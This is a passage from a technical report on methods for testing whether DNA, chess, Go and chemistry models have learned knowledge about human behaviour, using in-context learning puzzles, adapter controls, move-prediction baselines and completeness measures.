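|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 1 billion parameters | 13.1 | 18.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion | 14.5 | 22.6 | 29.8 | 41.0 |
| Evo 2, 40 billion | 15.0 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 13.1 | 16.4 | 20.4 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 14.0 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 33.8 |

The models improved with more examples, but the baseline did not. The largest Evo 2 gained about 3.7 percentage points each time the number of examples doubled, and it was significantly ahead of the baseline from 16 examples on. The Qwen3 models were consistently ahead only at 128 examples, except for the smallest, which was not consistently ahead at any number.

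A model that beats this baseline could still be ignoring the inputs and using some subtler pattern in the outputs. Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with the earlier one, checked for this in a follow-up, *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*. They ran the 100 rules again with 128 trials per rule instead of 8, then repeated everything with the outputs shuffled among the examples. Shuffling keeps the same outputs in the prompt but breaks their connection with the inputs. Given 64 examples, the largest Evo 2 was right 33.2% of the time with correct pairs and 15.2% with shuffled ones, while Qwen3-14B was right 30.0% and 16.1% of the time. Models of proteins, images, time series and integer sequences also did better with correct pairs, and the gap across all six kinds of model ranged from 9.9 to 31.4 percentage points. A tester can therefore expect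 to teach at least some new tasks to many scientific models by example.

### An ability that the format hid

The oddest result in the original experiment came from the simplest rule, copying the input. After 128 examples, Evo 2 copied correctly in 62.5% of trials and Qwen3-14B in 12.5%. With eight trials per rule, that is five successes against one. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 12% of the time, so it is weak evidence about which model copies better. But Breslow and colleagues report that Qwen3 learns to copy without trouble when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. Its scores also rose sharply whenever the prompt contained 0s and 1s. A tester who used only the random-digit version might have wrongly concluded that Qwen3-14B can't copy eight symbols.

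The format may well have suited Evo 2 better. It was trained on long sequences of the same four letters, while ordinary text rarely contains long strings of digits. Breslow and colleagues therefore treat the experiment as proof that a DNA model can learn from examples, and don't conclude that Evo 2 is the better learner.

A failure in an unfamiliar encoding is weak evidence that an ability is missing. In the follow-up, the researchers gave a small chess model, trained on games from the website Lichess, a version of the puzzles with four-bit strings. White and Black each made one of four knight moves, with each move standing for two bits, and then moved the knights back. The model's accuracy rose with more examples, but it rose just as much when the pairs were shuffled, so the model was not using the rule. Several other encodings in chess moves also failed. Breslow and colleagues say these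 failures can't show that the ability is absent, because a better encoding might reveal it. They suggest treating each failure as evidence in a Bayesian calculation.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and a 40% chance that any given encoding would reveal the ability if it existed. After one failure, the probability that the model has the ability is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%. After a second, it is still about 26%, assuming the two encodings fail for unrelated reasons. It makes more sense to first find an encoding in which the model can copy, and only then test what it knows about minds.

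Why use meaningless puzzles at all? Breslow and colleagues considered semantic tasks, such as matching countries to capitals or spotting malformed proteins, and rejected them because success depends on what a model met in training as well as on how well it learns from examples. They also rejected translating existing language benchmarks into nucleotides. The language model would keep the advantage of its home subject, while the DNA model would have to work with strings that are unnatural to it. According to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025), Evo 2 learned from more than 128,000 genomes, which gave it no reason to learn how anybody might spell "basket" in DNA. (Text written as nucleotides does have a use in compression tests.)

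These are good reasons if the goal is to compare two learners fairly, but a tester of social knowledge wants to find out what the model already knew, which the bit puzzles deliberately exclude.

Examples can draw on a model's prior knowledge if their material exists in the model's alphabet. Breslow and colleagues also tested whether the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 could identify stretches of human DNA as promoters, the regions where a cell starts reading a gene. After each example they wrote a label, which ended in 24 copies of one random letter for "yes" or of another for "no". For a new stretch of DNA, they compared how probable the two labels were under the model. Its accuracy was 48.2% with one example, 63.6% with 16 and 68.6% with 256. Shuffling the labels of the 16 examples lowered accuracy to 50.2%. A tester can thus put a yes-or-no question to a DNA model without words, but only if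 the answer is yes for some DNA sequences, which rules out a question about Sally.

### Sally's rule in nucleotides

A tester can still write the logical form of Sally's problem in nucleotides. The following design was constructed for this report, not taken from a published test. It uses the three bits of the eight-case table: the marble's first location (*a*), its final location (*b*), and whether Sally saw the move (*s*). The right answer is still *b* when *s* is 1 and *a* when *s* is 0.

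Three bits allow only eight different inputs, so a prompt with a few dozen examples would show all of them, and the model could answer by finding an exact match. The tester therefore adds five irrelevant bits. That makes 256 possible inputs, and the model has to discover which three positions matter. For each trial, the tester picks new positions and new letters. Suppose *a*, *b* and *s* are in the second, fifth and seventh places, T is 0 and A is 1. Two of the examples could be

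ATATAATT, with the answer T

ATATAAAT, with the answer A

The marble moves from place 0 to place 1 in both strings. Sally misses the move in the upper string and sees it in the lower one. The strings differ only in their seventh letter.

The tester scores matched pairs, as before. The prompt also needs enough examples to rule out always copying *b*. An example does this only if the marble moved unseen, which happens in a quarter of the strings. The chance that no example rules it out is about 10% with eight random examples and about 1% with sixteen.

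If Evo 2 learns the rule perfectly, it has learned a switch, in which one symbol determines which of two others to copy. Electronic circuits called multiplexers do the same thing without understanding anything about Sally. Randomizing the letters and positions also removes what little meaning the rule had. An absurd rule would send Sally to the old place if she saw the move and to the new one if she didn't. With *a* and *b* in random positions, the sequences don't distinguish that rule from the correct one.

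A more informative test would compare how many examples the model needs for the switch and for other rules that depend on three bits. If training has led the model to expect switches, it should need fewer examples for the switch. Of the possible rules that give a one-bit answer, 12,208 depend on exactly three of the eight bits, and 336 of these are switches. Each answer in the prompt supplies at most one bit of information, so an ideal learner that treated all 12,208 rules as equally likely would need at least 14 examples to be sure of the right one. An ideal learner that expected a switch might need only nine. A tester who tries only 8, 16 and 32 examples could easily miss this difference of about five examples.

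The published rules don't provide a comparison. Only two of the 100 depend on exactly three bits, and both simply copy three bits to new places and set everything else to zero. A tester would have to write others, such as these:

| Rule | Answer | Score from copying one letter |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | *b* if *s* is 1, otherwise *a* | 75% |
| Majority | the value that at least two of the three have | 75% |
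| Conditional flip | *a*, reversed if *b* and *s* are both 1 | 75% |
| Parity | 1 if an odd number of the three are 1 | 50% |

All four rules give the answer 1 half the time. Parity is a poor comparison on its own because no single letter gives any clue to the answer, so a model could learn the switch faster than parity just by noticing partial clues. Models also have their own strengths. In the original experiment, Evo 2 was better at copying and at small local changes, while Qwen3 was better at rules that involve counting. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points with eight trials, which would hide most differences between rules, and 4.4 points with 128 trials.

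Even a clear advantage for the switch could have a dull explanation, since one thing depends on another in all sorts of sequences. Breslow and colleagues found in 2026 that correct pairing tends to help most on the same rules in different kinds of model, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.89 for every pair among five of the six kinds. An advantage that appeared in every kind of model would therefore probably come from something general about learning to predict sequences. An advantage would be more interesting if it appeared in a model that had learned from human material but not in a similar model that hadn't.

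A longer story would restore some of the meaning. The tester could use the eight bits as four pairs, each giving a place and whether Sally was watching, and make the answer the last place where she saw the marble. The comparison rule would be the first place where she saw it. Reversing the order of the pairs turns one rule into the other, so the two are equally complicated, and a model that learns the "last" rule faster seems biased toward replacing older observations with newer ones. This bias is closer to an idea of belief than a switch is, though it fits the village notice board equally well.

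### Training an adapter

Handwritten encodings can fail for reasons unrelated to the question, as the knight moves perhaps did. A tester could instead train a small adapter to find an encoding. The adapter turns the tester's questions into inputs that the model accepts and turns the model's outputs into answers, while the model's weights stay frozen.

This idea comes from research on attacks. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker could make an image classifier do a different job just by changing its input. If *f* is the frozen network and *g* is the new task, the attacker looks for an input mapping *h*₁ and an output mapping *h*₂ such that

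*h*₂(*f*(*h*₁(*x*))) ≈ *g*(*x*)

The experiments used six networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In one task, the networks had to count the squares in a small picture. The input mapping placed each picture in the middle of a larger image and surrounded it with the same frame of coloured pixels. The output mapping matched the first ten categories to the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares. Training changed only the frame. The networks then counted correctly in 97.6% to 99.99% of pictures. With other frames, they recognised handwritten digits about 95% to 98% of the time and sorted small photographs into ten new categories with 59% to 69% accuracy.

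A frame of this kind needs inputs that vary continuously, like the brightness of a pixel, but nucleotides are discrete. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) solved this problem by learning how to convert one set of symbols into another. One version of the method learns by trial and error from whether the classifier's outputs are right, so a tester may not need access to the model's weights.

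Scientists have since used the method in chemistry and biology. *Model Reprogramming* (2022) describes the general recipe, which puts an input layer and an output layer around a frozen model. *Reprogramming Language Models for Molecular Representation Learning* (2020) applied a text classifier to molecules. *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021) used image classifiers to detect splice junctions, the places where a cell cuts and rejoins its copy of a gene. *Reprogramming Pretrained Language Models for Antibody Sequence Infilling* (2022) used a frozen English language model to fill gaps in antibody sequences, and *Reprogramming Pretrained Language Models for Protein Sequence Representation Learning* (2023) extended the approach to other protein tasks. These applications bring scientific data to models of images or language. A tester would do the reverse, bringing questions about people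 to a scientific model, which is again a construction.

### When the adapter supplies the answer

Suppose an adapter receives *a*, *b* and *s* and trains on thousands of stories until a frozen DNA model answers correctly. The adapter might have learned to compute the switch itself and pass the model a string of eight As when the answer is "left" and eight Cs when it is "right". The model would only have to continue the string, so the tester would learn nothing about it from a perfect score.

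The frames that Elsayed and colleagues trained could not do the task themselves, because each frame was the same for every picture. The network had to do the processing, but it didn't need any relevant knowledge to do it. When Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the handwritten digits, so that they no longer resembled anything in a photograph, accuracy stayed at about 97%. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) left the inner weights of a Transformer at their random starting values and trained only the layers that turn symbols into numbers and back. The Transformer still reached perfect accuracy on all four algorithmic tasks. A large random network already performs many computations, and training the outer layers can be enough to pick out the useful ones.

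One control is to train the adapter on a task with random answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised it for probes of a network's internal activity. If a probe is supposed to recognise nouns and verbs, the control task gives every distinct word a random part of speech, and the probe has to learn those instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure as

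selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For Sally's problem, a tester could assign random answers to the eight combinations of *a*, *b* and *s*, with four answers of each kind. There are 70 such tables. If an adapter gets 98% on the switch and 97% on random tables, its selectivity is one percentage point, and it can evidently learn whatever rule the tester gives it. If it gets only 60% on random tables, its selectivity is 38 points, and something about the switch made it easier to learn than a random table. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clear real example of high selectivity, in which probes reached at least 99.97% on a parity task but stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50% on shuffled labels.

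Low selectivity is hard to interpret, however. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best strategy for a random task is pure memorisation, which makes it a strange comparison for a task with real structure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the underlying network was untrained. The trained network had therefore improved accuracy on the random task too, so low selectivity can reflect a rich model as well as an overpowered adapter.

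The tester therefore also needs to train the same adapter on an untrained copy of the model. If the adapter does equally well there, the model's training contributed nothing. Elsayed and colleagues ran this control on handwritten digits. Five of six untrained networks scored between 10% and 45%, where guessing would score 10%. They concluded that a network's original task matters for reprogramming.

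That conclusion now looks too strong. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, pointed out that the normalisation layers in these networks rescale signals using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so the layers do nothing. They fed each random network a single batch of 50 random images to set the averages and left all its weights random. They also blended each digit with the whole frame instead of placing it in the middle, which gave better results. The table combines the two experiments for the four networks tested in both.

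| Network | Trained | Untrained | Untrained, averages set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 45.4% | 90.2% |
| ResNet V2, 50 layers | 95.0% | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| ResNet V2, 101 layers | 96.6% | 17.6% | 90.9% |
| ResNet V2, 152 layers | 95.3% | 10.3% | 72.0% |

For the 152-layer network, the apparent benefit of training shrinks from 85 percentage points to 23. A tester who prepares the untrained copy carelessly could credit a model with a great deal of knowledge it doesn't have. A tester could also underestimate what a model knows when an adapter fails on it, since training may simply have made the model less flexible. Englert and Lazić proved that, for simple two-layer networks, long training on certain data can make reprogramming no better than guessing, even though random networks of that type can do the same kind of task almost perfectly.

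The two controls work best together. Suppose adapters on the trained model score 98% on the switch and 70% on random tables, and adapters on the untrained copy score 90% and 68%. Selectivity is 28 points for the trained model and 22 for the untrained one, so training accounts for at most six of the 28 points. Nobody has published this comparison for a question about minds.

A safer design would never train the adapter on Sally's false-belief rule, so the adapter could not learn the answer. The tester would train it on copying, reversing and other rules without a switch, freeze it, and only then present Sally's rule through examples in the prompt. The model would still get an encoding in which it can at least copy.

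## Predicting human moves in chess and Go

A tester doesn't have to invent an encoding when records of human behavior are already in the format of a model's inputs and outputs. Chess and Go players have left records of many millions of games, which show each move and the exact position in which a player chose it. A tester can hide a player's move, have a model assign probabilities to the legal moves, and check how well they fit the actual move. The recorded players also can't adapt to the model, whereas human partners in Overcooked can.

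The tester starts with games that the model can't have trained on, such as those played after its training ended. The model receives each position as it stood before the move. Suppose it gives three moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and the person played the second. Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which the model's top choice is the person's move, so this position counts as a miss. Log loss, here 1.5 bits, gives partial credit for the probability assigned to the person's move. *UniMaia* (2026), which steers a chess model with written prompts, also reports the average probability given to the human move (0.35 in this case).

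The tester then runs a human-free baseline on the same positions. People are trying to win, so any program that plays well will match many of their moves, even if it has learned nothing about people.

A playing program's probabilities describe the move it would make, which may differ from the move it would predict for a person. A program could have learned that people often fall for a certain trap and still avoid it in its own games. A low score therefore doesn't rule out knowledge about people, though a score well above the baseline is evidence of it.

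### A self-taught Go player

AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, learned Go from the rules and from games against itself, starting with random moves. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days the program won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained a comparison network of the same design to predict the moves of amateurs on the KGS Go server. They tested both networks, and a larger self-taught network that had trained for 40 days, on professional games. The table also shows each network's mean squared error in predicting who won. Always forecasting a 50% chance would give an error of 0.25.

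| Network | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, same size | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, larger | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games matched human moves 5.3 percentage points more often than the self-taught network of the same size. It reached 60.4% on amateur games it had not seen, so the gap might have been wider if it had trained on professional games. But it was a weaker player. When both used the same search method, the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn.

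The self-taught networks were also better at predicting who would win. (A sentence in the paper reverses this result, but its table of errors is clear.) The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers gave little weight to predicting winners when they trained the other network. Still, it shows that some facts about human games are easy to predict without knowing people. The winner is one of them, because whoever is ahead usually wins and a strong player can see who is ahead.

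A program can discover even moves that look like human tradition by playing against itself. Go professionals often play certain standard sequences in the corners of the board. Silver and colleagues found five of these sequences in AlphaGo Zero's games against itself, although it had never seen a person play them. It later preferred variations that professionals hadn't known. Matching a human custom is therefore weak evidence that a model knows about people until the tester has checked whether self-taught programs arrive at the same custom.

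### Nine groups of chess players

Chess has a much larger public record. The free website Lichess publishes its games and gives every player a skill rating. A player with a 200-point advantage wins roughly three times in four. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) used these games to compare three families of chess programs, at a time when the average rating was about 1525.

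The researchers built nine test sets of 10,000 games, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Both players in a game had to be in the same band. They dropped the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. Each band still had about 500,000 positions, so chance would shift a measured accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

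The first family was Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches ahead and, at that time, judged positions by rules that human experts had developed. The researchers capped its search at depths from 1 to 15. The second, Leela, is an open-source version of AlphaZero that learned by self-play, and they used eight snapshots from its training. They built the third, Maia, themselves, as nine networks, each trained on 12 million human games from one rating band to predict the next move.

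| Model | Band where it did best | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela 2200 | 1100 | 37.1% |
| Leela 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

(The numbers after "Leela" come from its own scale and aren't comparable with human ratings.)

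Stockfish matched 33% to 41% of human moves. Every version predicted stronger players better, and at almost every rating the strongest versions were the best predictors. The best version for predicting a weak player is therefore usually one that plays far better than that player. Reducing Stockfish's search weakens its play but doesn't make its moves much more human.

Leela reached 46% accuracy. Maia's worst result was also 46%, when the model trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of players rated 1100. Letting Maia search ahead, even briefly, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, although search is what makes AlphaZero-style programs so strong at playing.

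### What a peak shows

The Leela 2700 snapshot matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. This suggests that it had not learned how players at a particular level behave, since it would then have predicted those players better than others. A tester who saw only the 40% could mistake it for evidence that the model had learned something about people. Each Maia model, by contrast, predicted one rating band best, usually one band above the one it had trained on.

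The pattern is clearer over a wider range of ratings. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) regrouped the test positions from the 2020 study, added stronger players, and ran old and new models on them. Their model, Maia-2, is a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs.

| Model | Players up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Above 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
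| Best of three Leela versions | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
| Maia 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Strong players choose good moves more often, so a program that knows only chess should predict moves better as the players improve, and Stockfish and Leela both do. Maia 1100 gets worse, which is hard to explain unless it learned something about weaker players. It beats Leela by 11 points in the weakest group and loses to it by almost 3 in the strongest, despite having trained on 12 million human games. Knowledge of one population can therefore hurt predictions about another, and a single overall accuracy figure would not show this.

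The tester needs to see both high accuracy and a peak, though, because a falling curve isn't enough by itself. Early snapshots of Leela also predicted the weakest players best, presumably because the snapshots played badly themselves, but they matched at most 37% of those players' moves, against about 51% for Maia 1100.

The choice of score can matter too. On another set of positions, Tang and colleagues measured the perplexity of three Maia models, where lower is better. Maia 1900 had the lowest perplexity for all three groups of players. Even for players rated up to 1600, its perplexity was 4.44, compared with 5.05 for Maia 1100. One model's top choices can therefore match a group best while another model's probabilities fit that group better, so I would not rely on a peak in accuracy alone.

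When a model takes a rating as input, a tester can check its effect more directly by keeping the board the same and changing only the rating. In Maia-2, changing the rating of the player to move altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%. In 27% of positions, the probability Maia-2 gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, as expected if people improve gradually. The same was true of the separate Maia models in only about 1% of positions.

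Leela and the Maia models share a basic design and differ mainly in whose games they learned from, so they make a natural pair of control models.

### Predicting mistakes

When a person plays the best move, a model can predict it by knowing either chess or people. Mistakes are a better test of what the model knows about people, because the move a strong player would choose is then the wrong prediction.

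McIlroy-Young and colleagues call a move a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. All their models matched bad moves less often than good ones. But the Maia models almost always matched more moves than any Leela snapshot, for both blunders and good moves. Some of the snapshots were very weak players, so playing badly is not enough to reproduce human mistakes.

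The researchers also trained separate networks to predict whether a player was about to blunder. Half of the test positions led to blunders, so guessing would score 50%. The best network scored 67.7% from the board alone and 71.7% when it also received information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. For positions that more than ten players had faced, another network predicted whether over a tenth of those players had blundered, and it was right 76.9% of the time. These networks learned from labelled blunders, so their success shows that human error is predictable from the board, but not that a model trained for something else would learn to predict it.

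Time pressure is a useful test because it changes how people play much more than which move is best. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two nearly identical networks on Lichess games and gave only one of them the clock time as input. They then sampled moves from each network's predicted probabilities. In positions where players had less than 5% of their starting time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the network with the clock on 11.4%, and the one without it on 9.5%. When the researchers gave the first network the same positions with a comfortable amount of time, its rate fell to 9.0%. Only the clock had changed, so the network must have learned how people play when they are in a hurry.

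A tester can also score how well a model predicts people's mistakes, even if nobody trained it to do so. The following method is a proposal, not a published test. The tester selects positions in which people didn't play the best move, deletes that move from the model's list, and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the best move 0.5, the mistake that the person made 0.3 and all other moves 0.2. After rescaling, the mistake has a probability of 0.6 and the loss is 0.74 bits. A self-taught program might give the same moves 0.9, 0.02 and 0.08, in which case the mistake has a rescaled probability of 0.2 and the loss is 2.32 bits. Rescaling removes the penalty for expecting good play, so the difference of 1.58 bits reflects only how well each predicts which mistake the person would make. The baselines should include weak self-taught programs, since some mistakes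 are tempting to any poor player.

### Newer models and messier records

Predictors have improved since 2020, but their published scores often can't be compared directly because they come from different positions. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested Maia-3 on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games, a set assembled for an earlier model called Allie. On these positions, Maia-3 matched 57.1% of the players' moves, compared with 55.9% for Allie, 53.7% for GPT-3.5 (a general language model), 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia models. The comparison included no self-taught program, so it can't show how much of the 57.1% requires knowledge of people.

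*Otter* (2026) reports higher accuracy than Maia-2 for players at every level, but it takes Maia-2's figures from the published paper, so differences between the tests could account for part of the gap. Dziwniel and Lu avoided this problem by running Maia-3 and a larger version of their own model on the same games from May 2026. With the position filters that Maia-3's developers use, their model scored 57.88% and Maia-3 scored 57.46%. Without the filters, the scores were 56.79% and 55.45%. Removing the filters lowered Maia-3's score by two points, more than the difference between the models in either comparison.

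Researchers usually filter out opening moves and time scrambles as noisy, but a tester looking for human habits may want to keep them. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) built seven simple models, one for each skill group, that predict a move from only the previous four. The models are given neither the board nor the rules, so they sometimes predict illegal moves. The researchers then identified the players' skill group by checking which model gave the highest probability to the first 16 moves of a game, counting both players' moves. This was right 31.7% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. With 100 moves, the figure dropped to 26.8%. These results suggest that the opening holds a good deal of information about the players' skill.

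Earlier moves can also help predict the next one because people make plans and stick to them, even though the best move in a chess position hardly ever depends on how the players got there. Monroe and colleagues found that showing their model the previous seven positions substantially improved its predictions, while extending this to 31 brought no significant further gain. In another hypothetical test, a tester could find pairs of games that reach the same position by different routes and check whether a model's probabilities shift in the same direction as people's choices.

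Some supposedly human game records come from programs. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, checked the accounts behind highly rated Lichess games and removed declared engines and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. These accounts had supplied 76% to 98% of the moves in collections of games by players rated above 3000, so a self-taught program could score very well on those collections by predicting other programs. Carlson found almost no contamination at club level, so it probably didn't affect the 2020 results.

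### Measuring completeness

An accuracy of 46% is hard to judge without knowing what accuracy is possible. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, give the example of a prediction that is right 55% of the time. That would be remarkable for stock prices and terrible for the movement of the planets. They therefore measure how much of the achievable improvement over a baseline a predictor attains:

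completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

A predictor scores 0 if it is no better than the baseline and 1 if it does as well as possible. This measure can reverse first impressions of a model. In the data tested, a leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete despite large errors, while the best model tested of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete.

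Error is 1 minus accuracy, so a tester can put accuracies straight into the formula. In the 1900 band, Stockfish scored 41.1%, Leela 46.0% and Maia 52.9%. With Stockfish as the baseline and Maia as a stand-in for the best possible predictor, Leela's completeness is

(46.0 − 41.1) / (52.9 − 41.1) = 4.9 / 11.8 ≈ 0.42

Leela would seem to have 42% of the available knowledge about how these people play, although it was not trained on any human games. The table repeats the calculation with other baselines. The figure for random moves assumes about 30 legal moves per position.

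| Baseline | Its accuracy | Stockfish, depth 15 | Leela 3200 | Maia 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal move | 3% | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 0.33 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 0 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |

Leela's score ranges from 0.86 to 0 depending on the baseline, even though its moves stay the same. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest random guessing as one baseline, which makes sense for measuring how well a theory predicts behaviour overall. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) describes the baseline as the performance achievable without the theory under evaluation. In a test of social knowledge, that means the performance achievable without knowledge of people, so the baseline should play excellent chess.

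Stockfish is also a poor choice because human experts helped write the rules it used in 2020, whereas Leela's training was free of human influence. Leela is the proper baseline of the two, and its score against itself is zero by definition. The choice of baseline also changes other programs' scores. A program of unknown origin that matched 48% of moves in this band would have a completeness of 0.58 against Stockfish, 0.29 against Leela, and zero against a second self-taught program that also matched 48%.

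The Go results can mislead in the same way. If the smaller self-taught network is the baseline and the network trained on human games sets the ceiling, the larger self-taught network scores 2.3/5.3, or 0.43. All of this apparent knowledge of professionals came from a bigger network and more self-play. A tester should therefore try several self-taught programs of different sizes and strengths and use the one that predicts people best as the baseline, even if it isn't the strongest player.

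Completeness also depends on how strong the players are. With Stockfish as the baseline and Maia-2 as the ceiling, the figures from Tang and colleagues give the best Leela version a completeness of 0.24 for players rated up to 1600, 0.32 for the middle group and 0.44 for those above 2000. This increase with skill suggests that Leela's apparent knowledge of people is really knowledge of chess.

Carlson found a similar pattern. Adding Stockfish's evaluations to a model of human play reduced its log loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. In Go, adding the results of a search made almost no difference for amateurs but reduced the loss by about 2% for professionals. Predicting weaker players' moves is a better test of whether a model has learned about people, because those moves differ more from good play.

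### An unknown ceiling

The top of the scale is uncertain too. Maia 1900 was the best predictor in the 2020 comparison, but nothing suggests it was the best possible. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that any algorithm's performance gives only a lower bound on what is achievable. If the true ceiling in the 1900 band were, hypothetically, 58%, Leela's completeness against Stockfish would fall from 0.42 to 0.29 and Maia's from 1 to 0.70. Maia-3's 57.1% can't be used instead of the hypothetical figure because it comes from other positions.

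Human accuracy at predicting expert moves is also only a lower bound on how predictable those moves are, and later programs may exceed it. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a network that predicted 55% of expert moves, matching the accuracy of a strong human player ranked 6 dan.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the ceiling with a table that records what people did in each situation and predicts the most common response. This works only when many people have faced the same situation. Most chess positions occur once, but opening positions recur. Suppose 1,000 players of similar rating reached the same position, and 450 chose one move, 350 another and 200 a third. No predictor given only the board and the rating can be expected to match more than about 45% of such players, or to have an average loss much below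 1.51 bits. A tester could build the table from half of the players and check it on the other half, which would give a real ceiling, though only for openings.

Any such ceiling depends on the predictor's inputs. Two players facing the same board may have different amounts of time left, and adding the clock as an input makes their choices more predictable. Completeness figures are therefore comparable only when they use the same positions and the same inputs.

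The baseline matters more than the ceiling if a tester only wants to know whether a model has learned anything about people. A wrong estimate of the ceiling changes the size of a positive score but not its sign, whereas a baseline that plays too weakly can make a score positive when it should be zero.

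## Detecting human habits learned from scientific data

Scientific data are supposed to describe nature, but they also reflect human decisions, less obviously than records of chess games do. People chose which chemicals to mix, which species to sequence and which days to drive to work. A model that learns from the data may learn some of those choices along with the science. To find out, a tester picks a quantity set by human choice rather than by nature, then checks whether the model predicts it better than the science alone allows.

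It is harder to tell what the science alone allows in chemistry than what the rules alone allow in chess. A self-taught chess program provides a baseline without human influence by generating its own games, but chemistry needs experiments, which people normally have to choose. The closest equivalent is a set of experiments chosen at random.

### Popular ingredients

In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) studied reactions that grow crystals of metal oxides with the help of amines, a family of nitrogen-containing molecules. A public database held 5,010 of these crystal structures, made with 415 amines. Seventy of the amines appeared in 79% of the structures. On average, each of those 70 appeared in about 18 times as many structures as each of the others.

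A predictor that treats all 415 amines as equally likely has a loss of 8.7 bits per structure. One given only the list of the 70 popular amines and their combined share has a loss of about 7.4 bits. This reduction of 1.3 bits reflects chemists' habits only if the popular amines don't work better than the others. Popular choices can work better. Polyethylene glycol, an additive that helps proteins crystallise, appears in 36% of the entries in a database of protein structures, and Jia and colleagues think its success rate of 59% would justify using it even more often. A model that favours it may therefore have learned only about chemistry.

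Jia and colleagues tested the chemical explanation for the amines' popularity. They bought 27 popular amines and 28 that were unpopular or missing from the database. The two groups did not differ significantly in price. They ran 548 reactions, about ten per amine, choosing the acidity and quantities at random. The students who scored the crystals didn't know which amines were popular. At least one reaction produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the other 28 (75%).

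With so few amines, the popular ones could still have a true advantage of up to about 12 percentage points, but that is far too small to explain an 18-fold difference in use. A more serious limitation is that every reaction made a vanadium borate, while the database covers many kinds of metal oxide. Some popular amines may do better with other metals.

Chemists also chose reaction conditions out of habit. In 557 earlier reactions from the laboratory's notebooks, students had almost always used pH 8, the value in a published recipe. The random reactions succeeded over a wide range of pH.

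A tester could use these results on a model that proposes recipes, though nobody appears to have published such a test. The tester would pair amines that cost the same and did equally well in the random experiments but differ in popularity. If the model gives the popular amine a probability of 0.04 and the other 0.005, it favors the popular one by a factor of 8, or 3 bits, and there is no chemical reason for this in the experiments' results.

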